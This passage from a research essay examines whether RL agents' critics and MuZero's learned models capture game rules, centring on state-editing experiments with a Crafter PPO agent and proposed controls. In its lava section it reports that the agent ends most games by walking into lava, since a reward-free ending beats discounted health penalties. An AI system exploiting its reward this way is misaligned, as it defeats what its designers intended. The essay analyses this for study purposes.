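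Even for the agent's own policy, the error grew quickly with the number of steps. It was also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose, in every game and at every stage of training. When He and colleagues used a model from early in training to evaluate the agent's later, better policy, the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They were less noticeable in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

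Next, He and colleagues tested whether the model was good enough to plan with. MuZero normally uses its policy network to suggest which moves to search. They gave all moves equal weight instead, and estimated the values of the final positions by random play inside the model rather than with the value network. In Lunar Lander and Breakout this search failed completely. In Cart Pole it had some success but did much worse than the same search with the real rules. With the policy network's suggestions restored, planning in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the real rules did. In Breakout it never beat the policy network.

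The likely cause of these errors is limited experience, since the training data come from the agent's own play and contain few of the moves it avoids. Value equivalence doesn't explain them, because a value-equivalent model may be wrong about the position but must get the values right, and MuZero's reward totals were wrong. A critic that learns from its own agent's games also has limited experience, in addition to the ambiguity in the equations.

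In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden states directly. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. The model ran five steps ahead in training, and they tested it to 20 steps and beyond. In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps and became blurry by about 20, but still broadly followed the game. In the Atari games, the decoded screens followed the game only at five steps, and balls, paddles and ghosts blurred or disappeared.

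The board-game results are weaker evidence for a learned transition function than they look, because the decoder's loss also covered the predicted hidden states. This version of MuZero was therefore partly trained to predict future boards. The results show that the dynamics network can learn the rules of Go reasonably well when it is trained this way, but not that training it to predict values alone would have been enough. Guei and colleagues cite earlier work in which MuZero's predicted hidden states often drifted away from the ones it computed from real observations.

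### How MuZero plays well anyway

Different rules can produce the same values partly because of averaging. MuZero's search scores a move by averaging the values of many positions that might follow it. Guei and colleagues compared single predicted values in Go with averages over 15 and 30 successive predictions, and the averages had much smaller errors, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no real difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Averaging has limits, however. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

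The policy network also helps by favouring moves that the agent usually plays, for which the model is most accurate. He et al. suggest that this keeps the search out of regions where the model is unreliable, as well as saving time.

MuZero also depends less on deep search than one might expect. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested reduced versions on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and 9×9 Go. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full program. A version that looked only one step ahead, and only when computing its training targets, reached a median of 46.7%. Using full search only to compute the targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. Adding a loss for reconstructing observations made the model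 slightly more accurate but changed the agent's behavior little. Strong play is therefore weak evidence that MuZero's model is accurate, even though the program plans with it.

A Gomoku search tree shows that a model can produce good values while breaking the game's rules. Guei and colleagues found branches where a player put a stone on an occupied point, and others where White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards in these branches were blurry. Yet the values after the end of the game still favoured the real winner, and on average they stayed accurate for about ten more steps. The dynamics network had not learned to end the game after a win, but it preserved the result in later steps.

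### Whether an optimal player discards parts of the board

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from value equivalence. Othello-GPT, the move-predicting network described earlier, seemed to represent the board worse when trained on good play than when trained on legal moves. One explanation commentators gave was that optimisation should produce this difference. On this view, reward depends only on the result of the game, so information about the board that can't change the result wastes capacity, and a fully trained player will drop it. As an extreme case, suppose Othello had a button marked "win" that a player could press on the first turn. An optimal agent would press it and never need to learn anything else about the game. Chess endgame tables also play perfectly without containing any general concepts of chess.

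Real Othello contains information that a player could safely ignore. The board has 64 squares, and the winner is the player with more discs at the end. Once Black has 33 discs that White can never flip, Black is certain to win, whatever is on the other 31 squares. A perfect value network can therefore ignore those squares if the reward is only for winning, but not if the reward is the margin of victory, which still depends on them.

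The theory partly supports this. Grimm and colleagues consider games whose state has two parts, where the second part never affects the value under any of the policies in question. A model can then assign any dynamics to the second part and remain properly value equivalent. This doesn't show that training will produce a model with the wrong dynamics. Training needs some reason to remove a feature that the network already represents, and a large network with spare capacity may gain nothing from removing it. Critics in the same discussion objected that nobody has shown that deep reinforcement learning converges to such a stripped-down solution. They added that many different sets of weights can produce the same optimal policy, and that some of them use a model of the board.

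Deciding what is irrelevant can also be difficult. A network can ignore a background colour everywhere because it never matters, but a disc in Othello may be irrelevant in one position and decide the game in the next. To ignore the disc safely, the network has to detect that the outcome is settled, which depends on much of the board. I therefore expect a good player to lose some information in decided positions and keep most of it in close ones.

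The Othello networks are a poor test of the argument because they learned to predict moves, not to maximise reward. MuZero is a closer test. Guei and colleagues gave the final MuZero networks positions from early in training, when play was still weak. The decoded boards contained misplaced, blurry stones, and some Atari screens lacked the ball. One would expect this if strong players lose track of positions that no longer come up. But the decoder had also trained mainly on recent games, so it may have failed to read information that was still in the networks.

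Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions, then computed a transition function from its Q-values. The function was accurate even for the speeds of the joints, which do not appear in the reward. But joint speed affects where the fingertip goes next, and therefore affects the return. The experiment shows that an agent's values can carry information about a variable that isn't in the reward. This doesn't contradict the Othello argument, which is only that an optimal player will drop variables that have no effect on the return. The experiment didn't test any variables of that kind.

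The argument is therefore right about which information an optimal player doesn't need, but there is little evidence that training removes it. If a probe can't recover the contents of a square from a strong player's activations, it is worth first checking whether that square could still have changed the result. If it couldn't, the network may still follow the rules accurately wherever they affect the result.

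## Editing game states and watching the value: the Crafter experiments

Researchers can't identify a game's whole transition function from a critic's outputs, but they can check whether those outputs reflect particular rules. Naderi and colleagues did this for a PPO agent that plays Crafter. They took situations from the agent's own games, made one or two changes to each, such as removing a pickaxe, and checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the direction they expected from the rules.

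### The game and the agent

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Hafner (2021) introduced it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* to test many abilities in one environment. Every game has a new map of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes and mountains. The player sees four squares to each side and three up and down, or 63 of the map's 4,096 squares.

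The player has up to nine points each of health, food, water and energy. Food, water and energy run down over time, and when any of them reaches zero, health starts to fall. Zombies and skeletons also reduce health. The game ends when health reaches zero, when the player walks into lava, or after 10,000 steps.

Most of the reward comes from 22 achievements. Seven are for collecting things (wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds, saplings and water), six for making tools, and four for placing objects. The rest are for eating a cow, eating a plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after sleep. The player earns 1 the first time they complete each achievement in a game and nothing for repeating it. Losing a point of health also subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and regaining one adds 0.1.

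Many achievements depend on earlier ones. The player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone or coal, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Trying to mine something without the right pickaxe has no effect.

Naderi and colleagues trained their agent in Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. It can give the agent a list of 1,345 numbers instead of an image (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, *Craftax*, 2024). This makes precise edits easy, because replacing a diamond with stone means changing a few entries in the list. According to the documentation for EnvPool's *Craftax*, a later port, the list covers the local map, creatures, inventory and player status. The documentation doesn't mention a record of completed achievements. The agent also has no memory, so its critic has to estimate the remaining reward without information about which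 rewards the agent has already collected, and this affects how to read nearly all of the results.

The researchers trained the agent for 100 billion steps but tested a checkpoint saved at 10 billion, by which point further training had begun to bring smaller gains. They froze the network and recorded 10,000 new games totaling about 9.4 million steps. The agent completed almost every achievement in almost every game, but it collected a diamond in only 35.0% of games and ate a plant in about 19%.

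These two are difficult for people as well. In 100 games by five human experts, Hafner recorded success rates of 12% for diamonds and 8% for plants. Matthews and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory, and after 1 billion steps it also did everything reliably except these two. Discounting is probably part of the difficulty with plants. In Hafner's (2021) published game code, a sapling takes more than 300 steps to ripen, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for only 0.05 of its full value.

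### The expected-ordering test

Naderi and colleagues use the same procedure for all their main experiments:

1. Choose a set of states with some property, such as the agent facing a diamond.
2. Make several edited versions of each state, changing only the features under study.
3. Use knowledge of the game to write down which versions should have higher values.
4. Run the frozen critic on every version.
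5. Count the state as a success only if all the required inequalities hold.
6. Divide the number of successes by the number of states.

Suppose the critic gives 0.9 to a state with a diamond and an iron pickaxe, 0.4 to the same state with only the diamond, 0.3 with neither and 0.1 with only the pickaxe. If the ordering requires the version with both to have the highest value, this state counts as a success. If the value with only the diamond were 0.91, it would count as a failure.

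The algorithm in the paper requires a complete ranking of the versions, but the experiments require less. The diamond test, for example, only requires a particular one of four versions to rank first. A critic that ranked the four versions at random would pass that test 25% of the time, compared with about 4% if the test required a complete ranking. In the plant test, which compares only two versions, it would pass half the time.

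The score also ignores the size of the differences, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.9. For diamonds, the researchers found that requiring a difference of more than 0.00001 didn't change the result, but this check mainly rules out rounding errors.

| Test | States | What the ordering requires | Score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory swap | 10,000 pairs | A late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late observation | 89.06% | 88.45–89.67% |
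| Diamond | 3,483 | Diamond with iron pickaxe has the highest value of four versions | 95.61% | 94.92–96.27% |
| Iron | 6,567 | Iron with stone pickaxe has the highest value of four versions | 87.67% | 86.87–88.46% |
| Plant | 1,883 | A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 99.31% | 98.94–99.63% |
| Water | 9,473 | Visible water adds value, and adds most when health and water are both low | 82.25% | 81.48–83.01% |
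| Food | 9,692 | Visible cows add value, and add most when health and food are both low | 83.24% | 82.51–83.98% |

The intervals are narrow because there are thousands of games. But all the games come from one agent trained with one random seed, so the intervals don't measure how much the scores would vary between separately trained agents.

### Inventory as a measure of progress

The idea for the inventory test came from a plot of the critic's estimates over a single game. The estimate was high at the start and fell quickly as the agent collected achievements. By step 300 the agent had nearly everything except the diamond, and the estimate was close to zero. It stayed there until a brief rise around step 610, when the agent found a diamond.

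Since the agent has no memory, something in the current observation had to indicate how far the game had progressed. Naderi and colleagues suspected the inventory, which fills up as the game goes on. They took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, one at a time. The agent's value estimate generally fell as they added items.

An item in the inventory has two opposite implications for future reward. A stone pickaxe lets the agent mine iron, which raises the expected return. But it also means the agent has already collected the reward for making a stone pickaxe, and probably several earlier rewards, which lowers the expected return.

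To test this at scale, the researchers took two observations from each of the 10,000 games, one 20% and one 80% of the way through (roughly steps 126 and 504 in a game of the median length, 632 steps). They swapped the 12 inventory entries between the two observations and left health, food, water, energy, terrain and creatures unchanged. A pair counted as a success if the late inventory gave a lower value than the early one in both observations.

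This happened in 8,906 pairs. In another 100 pairs, the two inventories were identical, so the test could not succeed. Without those pairs, the score is 89.96%.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned that the game's reward is finite and that it uses inventory as a heuristic for progress. The test directly supports the claim about inventory. The critic has also clearly learned to expect less reward when the inventory is fuller. For a network that can't see the list of achievements, that is a large part of what knowing that reward is finite would involve.

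The heuristic is sensible given the critic's inputs, but imperfect. For instance, the agent uses up wood when it makes a table, so an inventory without wood doesn't mean the reward for collecting wood is still available.

### Diamonds, iron and ripe plants

The diamond test is the most important one for the claim about rules. A diamond is valuable to the agent only if the agent can mine it, so the test shows whether the critic responds to a combination of conditions.

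From each game in which the agent collected a diamond, the researchers selected the state just before it collected its first one. The agent had to be awake, facing the diamond and carrying an iron pickaxe. They then made four versions of each state, with or without the pickaxe and with or without the diamond. To remove the diamond, they replaced every visible diamond with stone.

If the agent has no iron pickaxe but is carrying the materials to make one, it could make the pickaxe and then mine the diamond, apparently earning 2 instead of 1. In the real game it had already made an iron pickaxe and would earn nothing for a second one, but the critic's input doesn't show this. Naderi and colleagues therefore excluded the 21 states in which the agent had at least one unit each of wood, stone, coal and iron. Of the remaining 3,483 states, 3,330 satisfied the ordering.

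The inventory effect makes this result more impressive. Removing an item usually raises the critic's estimate, so we would expect a lower estimate for the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe than for the version with only the diamond. Instead, the estimate was higher with both items in more than 95% of states. An additive critic of the kind described earlier would fail this test if the pickaxe lowered its total.

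The iron test has the same design. The researchers selected states immediately before the agent first mined iron, kept or removed the stone pickaxe, and kept the iron or replaced it with stone. They excluded the 3,281 states, a third of the total, in which the agent could have made another stone pickaxe from what it was carrying. The critic's values satisfied the ordering in 5,757 of the 6,567 remaining states.

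This score, 87.67%, is clearly lower than the diamond score. Naderi and colleagues point out that the two tests use different sets of states, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Another possible reason is that a stone pickaxe is much easier to replace than an iron one. The agent can often find wood and stone nearby even if it isn't carrying them, and the exclusion rule does not cover those cases. Losing the pickaxe then delays the iron only a little and seems to make another reward available.

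For the plant test, the researchers used the 1,883 games in which the agent ate a ripe plant. In each game, they took the state just before the agent first ate one and changed the plant in front of it from ripe to unripe. The value fell in 1,870 of these states. The average drop across all 1,883 was 0.652, which is large given that eating the first plant gives a reward of 1.

The plant test has the highest score, but it is weaker evidence of rule knowledge than the diamond test. It changes only one feature, the ripe-plant symbol, which appears just before a reward whenever the agent eats its first plant. A critic could pass by associating that symbol with reward, without knowing anything else about plants. The researchers also note that an unripe plant may ripen later, so the test concerns whether the agent can eat the plant now, not the plant's total value.

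Similar limits apply to the other two tests. All the diamond states come from successful games and have a diamond within reach. They show how the critic values a diamond the agent is about to mine, but not whether the critic can judge if the agent could reach one across a lake. The replacement isn't neutral either, because stone still blocks the way and the agent can mine it.

### Water, food and health

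The tests for water and food look at how much a resource matters under different conditions. For water, Naderi and colleagues define

$$\Delta_W(h, r) = V(h, r, \text{water visible}) - V(h, r, \text{no water visible})$$

where $h$ is the agent's health and $r$ is its internal water level. If the critic gives 3.0 with a lake in view and 1.8 without it, then $\Delta_W$ is 1.2. The definition for food is the same, with cows in place of water.

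To find states where the resource was relevant, the researchers looked for moments exactly five steps before the agent drank water or ate a cow. They kept the first such state in each game if water or a cow was visible. They then made eight versions of each state by setting health to 2 or 9, setting the internal level to 0 or 9, and keeping or removing the resource. To remove the resource, they replaced water with grass or deleted the cows.

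The expected ordering requires $\Delta_W(2, 0)$ to be positive and larger than $\Delta_W$ in the other three conditions. In other words, seeing water should raise the value for an agent with low health and no water, and by more than it does when health, water or both are full. The overall scores were 82.25% for water and 83.24% for food, but the separate comparisons are more informative:

| Comparison | Water | Food |
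| --- | --- | --- |
| The resource adds value when health and the internal level are both low | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| It adds more than when health is low but the internal level is full | 98.47% | 99.82% |
| It adds more than when the internal level is empty but health is full | 85.63% | 83.53% |

The critic almost always valued water more when the agent was thirsty and cows more when it was hungry. Most of the failures came from the comparison between low and full health.

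The expected ordering is also most open to question in that comparison. An agent with 2 points of health and no water will soon die and lose all its remaining rewards, so finding water is urgent. In Hafner's code, thirst removes a point of health about every 16 steps, which gives the agent roughly 32 steps to live, against 144 for an agent with full health. But the healthier agent has more health to lose, and each lost point reduces its reward by 0.1. If few achievements remain, the total penalty it could avoid by drinking (up to 0.9, against 0.2) may matter more than the risk of an early death. The critic may therefore be right in some of the states counted as failures.

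### Development during training

Naderi and colleagues also tested the orderings for diamonds, iron and plants on checkpoints from different stages of training, using the same edited states each time. The scores for an achievement were noisy while the agent had never completed it, and rose once the agent began to succeed.

The agent learned the achievements at very different times:

| Share of games with the achievement | 10 million steps | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
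| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect iron | 0.9% | 76.5% | 93.4% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0% | 35.3% | 74.4% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Collect diamond | 0% | 0.7% | 14.9% | 30.5% | 41.7% |
| Eat plant | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 52.8% |

These percentages are rough. Those in the 10-billion column all match fractions with a denominator of 59, and those in the 100-billion column match fractions with a denominator of 36, which suggests that each percentage comes from only a few dozen games. The 35.0% diamond rate from the 10,000 evaluation games is more reliable than the 30.5% in the table.

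The timing makes it unlikely that the high scores come from the network's architecture or the edits themselves, since early checkpoints received the same edits. It is less useful for determining what the critic learned, because the critic's estimates can reflect the reward for a diamond only after the agent has collected some. This is true whether the critic learns the rule about pickaxes or just that diamonds and iron pickaxes together precede reward.

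### Why so many games end in lava

In 69.0% of the evaluation games, the agent died by walking into lava. The share was higher in games where it had collected a diamond (78.0%) than in games where it hadn't (64.2%). Naderi and colleagues argue that this follows from the way the game gives rewards.

Consider an agent that has completed every achievement and has full health. The only reward it can still earn is 0.1 for regaining a point of health, but it has to lose the point first. If it loses the point at step $D$ and regains it at a later step $U$, the discounted total is

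$$-0.1\,\gamma^{D-1} + 0.1\,\gamma^{U-1}$$

which is always negative, because the gain comes later and discounting reduces it more. With $D = 10$, $U = 36$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is about −0.02. If the agent runs out of food or water and can't recover, it can lose up to 0.9 before it dies. Walking into lava ends the game at once and, in the version used here, costs nothing. Once few achievements remain, ending the game can therefore give a higher return than continuing.

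The states just before the agent entered lava fit this account. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of them. In 99.2%, food, water or energy was at 2 or below, so the agent would probably soon lose health. Yet it still had full health in 57.2%. The researchers infer that the agent foresaw this loss and acted to avoid it.

The policy alone picks the actions, so a negative estimate can't directly cause a step into lava, although the critic's estimates did guide the policy's training. Some of the deaths may also be accidents. The agent goes to the mountains to find diamonds, and lava is found there too, which could contribute to the higher rate in games with a diamond.

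Training with a different reward gives better evidence. The researchers trained a second agent for 10 billion steps with a penalty of 2 for dying, which applied to death in lava but not to reaching the time limit. This agent no longer ended its games in the same way, and it did much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. The penalty gives the agent a reason to survive even when it has nothing left to collect, because delaying a penalty of 2 by a hundred steps discounts it to about 0.73. A longer game also leaves more time to find a diamond or wait for a plant to ripen. Part of the improvement could come from the learning rate, which fell to zero over the second agent's 10 billion steps but had fallen by only a tenth at that point in the first agent's training.

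The lava finding depends on a rule in Craftax-Classic that, according to Naderi and colleagues, lava carries no penalty. EnvPool's documentation is consistent with this, since it lists lava in the Classic version as an ending separate from death. In Hafner's original code, lava sets the player's health to zero and the reward includes the resulting loss, so walking into lava at full health reduces the reward by 0.9. Matthews and colleagues list differences in creatures and map generation between the two versions but don't mention this one. An agent trained in the original game would have much less reason to prefer lava.

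### What the researchers conclude

Naderi and colleagues start from three things an experienced Crafter player should know: that the world contains a limited amount of reward, what each achievement requires, and what makes health rise or fall. They conclude that the critic has learned all three, which they take as support for their view that it contains an implicit world model. They mainly argue that the edits separate causes from correlations, because the rest of the state stays the same and any change in the estimate must come from the edited feature. The diamond test, for example, shows that the critic doesn't simply respond to the presence of a diamond.

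This argument shows that the critic's output depends on the edited features, often in combination. The experiments are therefore evidence that the critic is sensitive to the game's rules, but not that the agent has a world model in the strict sense. The diamond result is good evidence of sensitivity to one particular rule.

The researchers found that in Crafter, inventory can dominate the critic's estimate even when other parts of the state matter more. They suggest that similar tests on more consequential agents could reveal which features influence predicted return too much before those features consistently affect behaviour.

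The paper's conclusion mistakenly lists the need for a stone pickaxe to collect coal among the rules the critic has learned. The experiment tested iron, and in Hafner's code, coal requires only a wood pickaxe.

### Limits the researchers admit

The method worked poorly for stone, which requires a wood pickaxe. By analogy with the diamond test, a state with stone and a wood pickaxe should have a higher value than one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic usually gives the state with the pickaxe a lower value. They attribute this to the strong influence of inventory and to the abundance of stone, which makes a targeted edit hard to design. They don't give a score for stone, so the results above exclude it.

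The lower value may be correct. Suppose the agent has a wood pickaxe and can mine its first stone immediately, for a reward of 1. Without the pickaxe, it might need five steps to make one and two more to mine the stone. Both rewards would still appear available to the critic, and together they are worth $0.99^5 + 0.99^7 \approx 1.88$. Even a critic that responds correctly to the rule would then give the state without the pickaxe a higher value. The same problem led the researchers to exclude some of the diamond and iron states, but it is harder to avoid early in the game, when wood is easy to find. The stone result therefore isn't good evidence that the critic has missed the rule, nor is it any evidence that the critic has learned it.

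The other limits concern the agent and its critic. The critic has no memory, so it can't use anything outside the agent's current view, such as a lake the agent passed fifty steps ago. Naderi and colleagues suggest adding a map that the agent builds as it explores. They also consider a single number too restrictive a summary of a state and propose a critic that outputs several values for different parts of the observation. With the present critic, a fall in the estimate after an edit could reflect a prediction of fewer achievements, more damage or an earlier death, and the number alone doesn't show which.

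## Controls that a state-editing test needs

Naderi and colleagues' critic scored 95.61% on the diamond test. This score rules out a critic that values a diamond merely for being there, but not several simple critics without a world model, which would score as well or better. Most of the objections below are inferred from Crafter's rules and the arithmetic of the tests, not taken from published findings. Naderi and colleagues don't report the controls that would settle them.

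### Why chance is too weak a rival

A critic that assigned each edited version an independent random value would pass the plant test 1/2 of the time and the diamond, iron and inventory-swap tests 1/4 of the time. The rate for the inventory swap is 1/4 because the test requires two inequalities between separate pairs of values, and each would hold half the time.

The water and food tests compare four differences, one for each combination of health and internal level. With random values, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so at least one is positive with probability $1 - (1/2)^4 = 15/16$. The largest is equally likely to be any of the four. The required difference is therefore both positive and the largest with probability

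$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{15}{16} = \frac{15}{64} \approx 0.23$$

All the reported scores are far above these levels. But a trained critic doesn't give random values. It tends to respond to the same edit in the same way, so a habit unrelated to the rule can pass the test in nearly every state. Here are some critics that would do so:

| Test | Pass rate of random values | A simple critic that passes |
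| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond, iron | 1/4 | Adds one amount for the resource and another for the pickaxe |
| Inventory swap | 1/4 | Subtracts a fixed amount for every item carried |
| Plant | 1/2 | Adds a fixed amount for a ripe plant |
| Water, food | 15/64 | Adds up health, internal level and visible resources, then takes the square root |

### Diamonds and iron

The additive critic described earlier is still a rival here. If it adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe, the four versions get 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The version with both ranks first in every state, but the interaction, which is how much more the diamond adds when the agent has the pickaxe, is zero:

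$$(0.7 - 0.2) - (0.5 - 0) = 0$$

Extra items tend to lower the estimate, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. An iron pickaxe might be an exception, because an agent needs it to collect a diamond, one of the few rewards left late in the game. The existing data could settle this, since two of the four versions of each state show how the pickaxe changes the estimate when there is no diamond.

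A positive interaction can also be misleading. If the additive critic squared its total, the four values would be 0, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49, and the interaction would be $(0.49 - 0.04) - 0.25 = 0.20$. A reversal, in which the pickaxe lowers the estimate without a diamond and raises it with one, is much better evidence because no additive total can produce this pattern, even after passing through an increasing function.

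Another useful control is to remove an item that resembles the pickaxe but can't mine anything. An iron sword requires the same kinds of materials as an iron pickaxe, and the agent makes the two about equally often. If removing the sword reduced the value of a diamond as much as removing the pickaxe did, the critic would be responding to advanced equipment in general. The stone sword could serve the same purpose in the iron test.

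A critic that passed all these tests would have learned a real interaction between the two features, but it wouldn't need a transition function to do so. A table of the average past return for each of the four combinations could give the same four values as a critic that predicts the next state, so editing only these two features can't distinguish the table from the critic.

### Plants, water and cows

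The plant test rules out a critic that ignores ripeness, but not one that associates the ripe-plant symbol with reward. One control is to put the ripe plant where the agent can't reach it, for example surrounded by water when the agent has no stone for a bridge. A critic that relies on the symbol would still give a high estimate.

A test could also check whether the value estimate drops by the right amount. If the agent could always eat the plant $k$ steps later instead, the correct drop would be $1 - 0.99^k$, which equals the observed average of 0.652 when $k$ is about 105. This calculation ignores the plant's value as food and the risk that the agent or the plant dies first. Researchers could measure how many steps the agent actually takes to eat such plants and compare that with 105.

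The water and food tests exclude a critic that values the resource equally in all conditions. They don't exclude one with diminishing returns. Consider a critic that adds the agent's health, its internal water level and 5 points for visible water, then takes the square root. When health is 2 and the water level is 0, seeing water raises its estimate from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{7}$, or by 1.23. The other three increases are smaller:

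| Health | Internal water level | Increase from seeing water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.55 |

This critic produces the full expected ordering, but it treats health, thirst and lakes as interchangeable points and doesn't represent that drinking relieves thirst.

To rule this out, researchers could test each resource against the need it doesn't meet. A lake should matter more to a thirsty agent than to an equally hungry one, and a cow should matter more to the hungry one. A square-root critic that also counted food would value the lake equally in both cases. Naderi and colleagues varied only the level that each resource restores.

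### Low estimates late in the game

The near-zero estimates late in the game are weak evidence that the critic has learned that reward is finite. In the game that Naderi and colleagues plot, the agent found its diamond 310 steps after the estimate had fallen close to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away is multiplied by $0.99^{310} \approx 0.04$, so the estimate should be close to zero even if the diamond is guaranteed.

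The same pattern would appear in a game with unlimited reward. If a game paid 1 every 310 steps forever, the value just after a payment would be

$$\frac{0.99^{310}}{1 - 0.99^{310}} \approx 0.05$$

An accurate critic would give estimates near zero most of the time, with a rise before each payment.

The inventory swap is better evidence because it keeps the terrain and the agent's health fixed. It rules out the possibility that the critic only recognizes places where late-game agents tend to be. But it doesn't distinguish rewards running out from rewards becoming rarer.

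Training with a higher discount factor would help. At 0.999, a reward 310 steps away keeps 73% of its value, so a remaining diamond should noticeably affect late-game estimates. Nothing in Crafter uses up diamonds, so the inventory shows whether the agent has already collected one. Adding a diamond to the inventory in a late state should then lower the estimate. A second option is to train an agent in a version of the game that rewards every repetition of an achievement. If the critic lowers its estimates because rewards run out, the effect of inventory should mostly disappear in this version.

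### Observation edits and world edits

The edits in these experiments change the critic's input but not the game's record of achievements, which Hafner hides from the agent. If researchers delete an iron pickaxe from the observation, the record still shows that the agent has made one, so making a second would earn no reward.

In normal play, tools stay in the inventory, so an agent without an iron pickaxe has never made one. A critic that has learned this should predict a reward for making the pickaxe whenever the inventory lacks one. That prediction would follow correctly from the critic's input, but it would be wrong in the edited world, where the agent has already made the pickaxe.

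The correct ordering of two states can depend on whether we value them from the observation alone or also account for the rewards the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent faces a diamond without a pickaxe, and needs $n$ steps to make the pickaxe and 5 more to mine the diamond. Going by the observation, both rewards are still available, so the state is worth $0.99^n + 0.99^{n+5}$. If the agent already holds the pickaxe, only the diamond reward remains, and the state is worth about 1. The state without the pickaxe is therefore worth more if $n$ is 66 or less. But if the agent has already collected the reward for the pickaxe, that state is worth only $0.99^{n+5}$, which is always less than 1.

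The exclusion rule doesn't cover states where the agent could gather the materials for a new pickaxe within 66 steps. In those states, a critic that passes the diamond test gives the wrong ordering for the observation and the right one for the edited world. We don't know how many of the 3,483 states are like this.

The inventory swap has the same problem. Putting an early inventory into a late observation makes it look like the start of a game, so the value estimate should rise, even though the agent has already collected most of the rewards in the actual game.

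A *world edit* avoids the ambiguity by changing the game's state and letting the game produce the new observation. This is practical in Craftax because, as Matthews and colleagues explain, the program exposes the entire environment state as a single object. A researcher can remove the pickaxe and also delete the achievement from the record, which tests whether the critic estimates value correctly from its input. A claim that the critic has learned the rules needs this version of the test. If the achievement stays in the record, the test measures how far the critic goes wrong when its input is misleading.

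Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) set a precedent for world edits in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could change its internal state. In Amidar, the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies. The researchers trained an agent with deep Q-learning and compared its value estimates with the returns it earned.

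In ordinary play, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and roughly balanced around zero. But the agent consistently overestimated the value of states it didn't normally visit, and of edited states it could never have reached. In one example, filling in a single segment before the game began put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

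The overestimates don't necessarily mean that the agent misjudged what the positions offered. After the most damaging edits, it mostly stood still. Witty and colleagues trained new agents from the edited starting positions, and these earned 77% of the normal reward when some segments were already filled and 90% when the player started somewhere else. The original agent's estimates may therefore have been closer to what a competent player would earn than to what it earned itself. They would still be wrong, because a value function is supposed to predict the return under the agent's own policy.

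### Simulated returns as the reference

Researchers can use simulation to avoid working out every ordering by hand. They start from the edited state, run the agent's policy $K$ times with fresh randomness, and average the returns:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)}$$

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) uses this average as a reference for judging critics, because single returns are noisy.

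To compare two versions of a state, it helps to use the same random numbers for both. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for pairs of actions in a simulated trading game, with 32 simulations per comparison. Suppose the returns in Crafter have a standard deviation of 0.8, and we want a standard error of 0.05 for the difference between two versions. With independent runs, we need $2 \times 0.8^2 / 0.05^2 = 512$ runs of each. If sharing random numbers produces a correlation of 0.9 between the paired returns, about 51 runs of each are enough. The correlation could be much lower in Crafter, because two games that start slightly differently may soon diverge.

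This control takes little compute. Fifty 500-step runs from each of the four versions of all 3,483 diamond states would total about 350 million steps. A reward 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01, so longer runs would add little. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO for a billion steps in under an hour on a single GPU. At that speed, the simulations would take about 20 minutes, or a few hours with 512 runs per version.

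These comparisons show that critics can be unreliable when two values are close. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a critic ranked 57% of 195 pairs of candidate actions correctly. Accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs with the smallest differences between the critic's values and 71% for the quarter with the largest. The reference was noisy because it used only three continuations per action. The critic correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always succeeded and the other always failed. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* similarly found that PPO critics could separate generally good states from bad ones but couldn't reliably rank two nearby actions from the same state.

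These critics were trained on other tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to Crafter. Still, they are a reason to require a minimum difference based on the critic's typical error. The diamond test's threshold of 0.00001 is far too small to reflect that error.

### Policy confounding

Even if a critic agrees with simulated returns wherever its agent normally goes, it may rely on a cue that works only because of the agent's habits. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that a network uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

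$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward that follows when these features occur in the agent's own play. On the right, "do" means setting the features to the same values by intervention and considering every state that shares them, including states the agent never visits.

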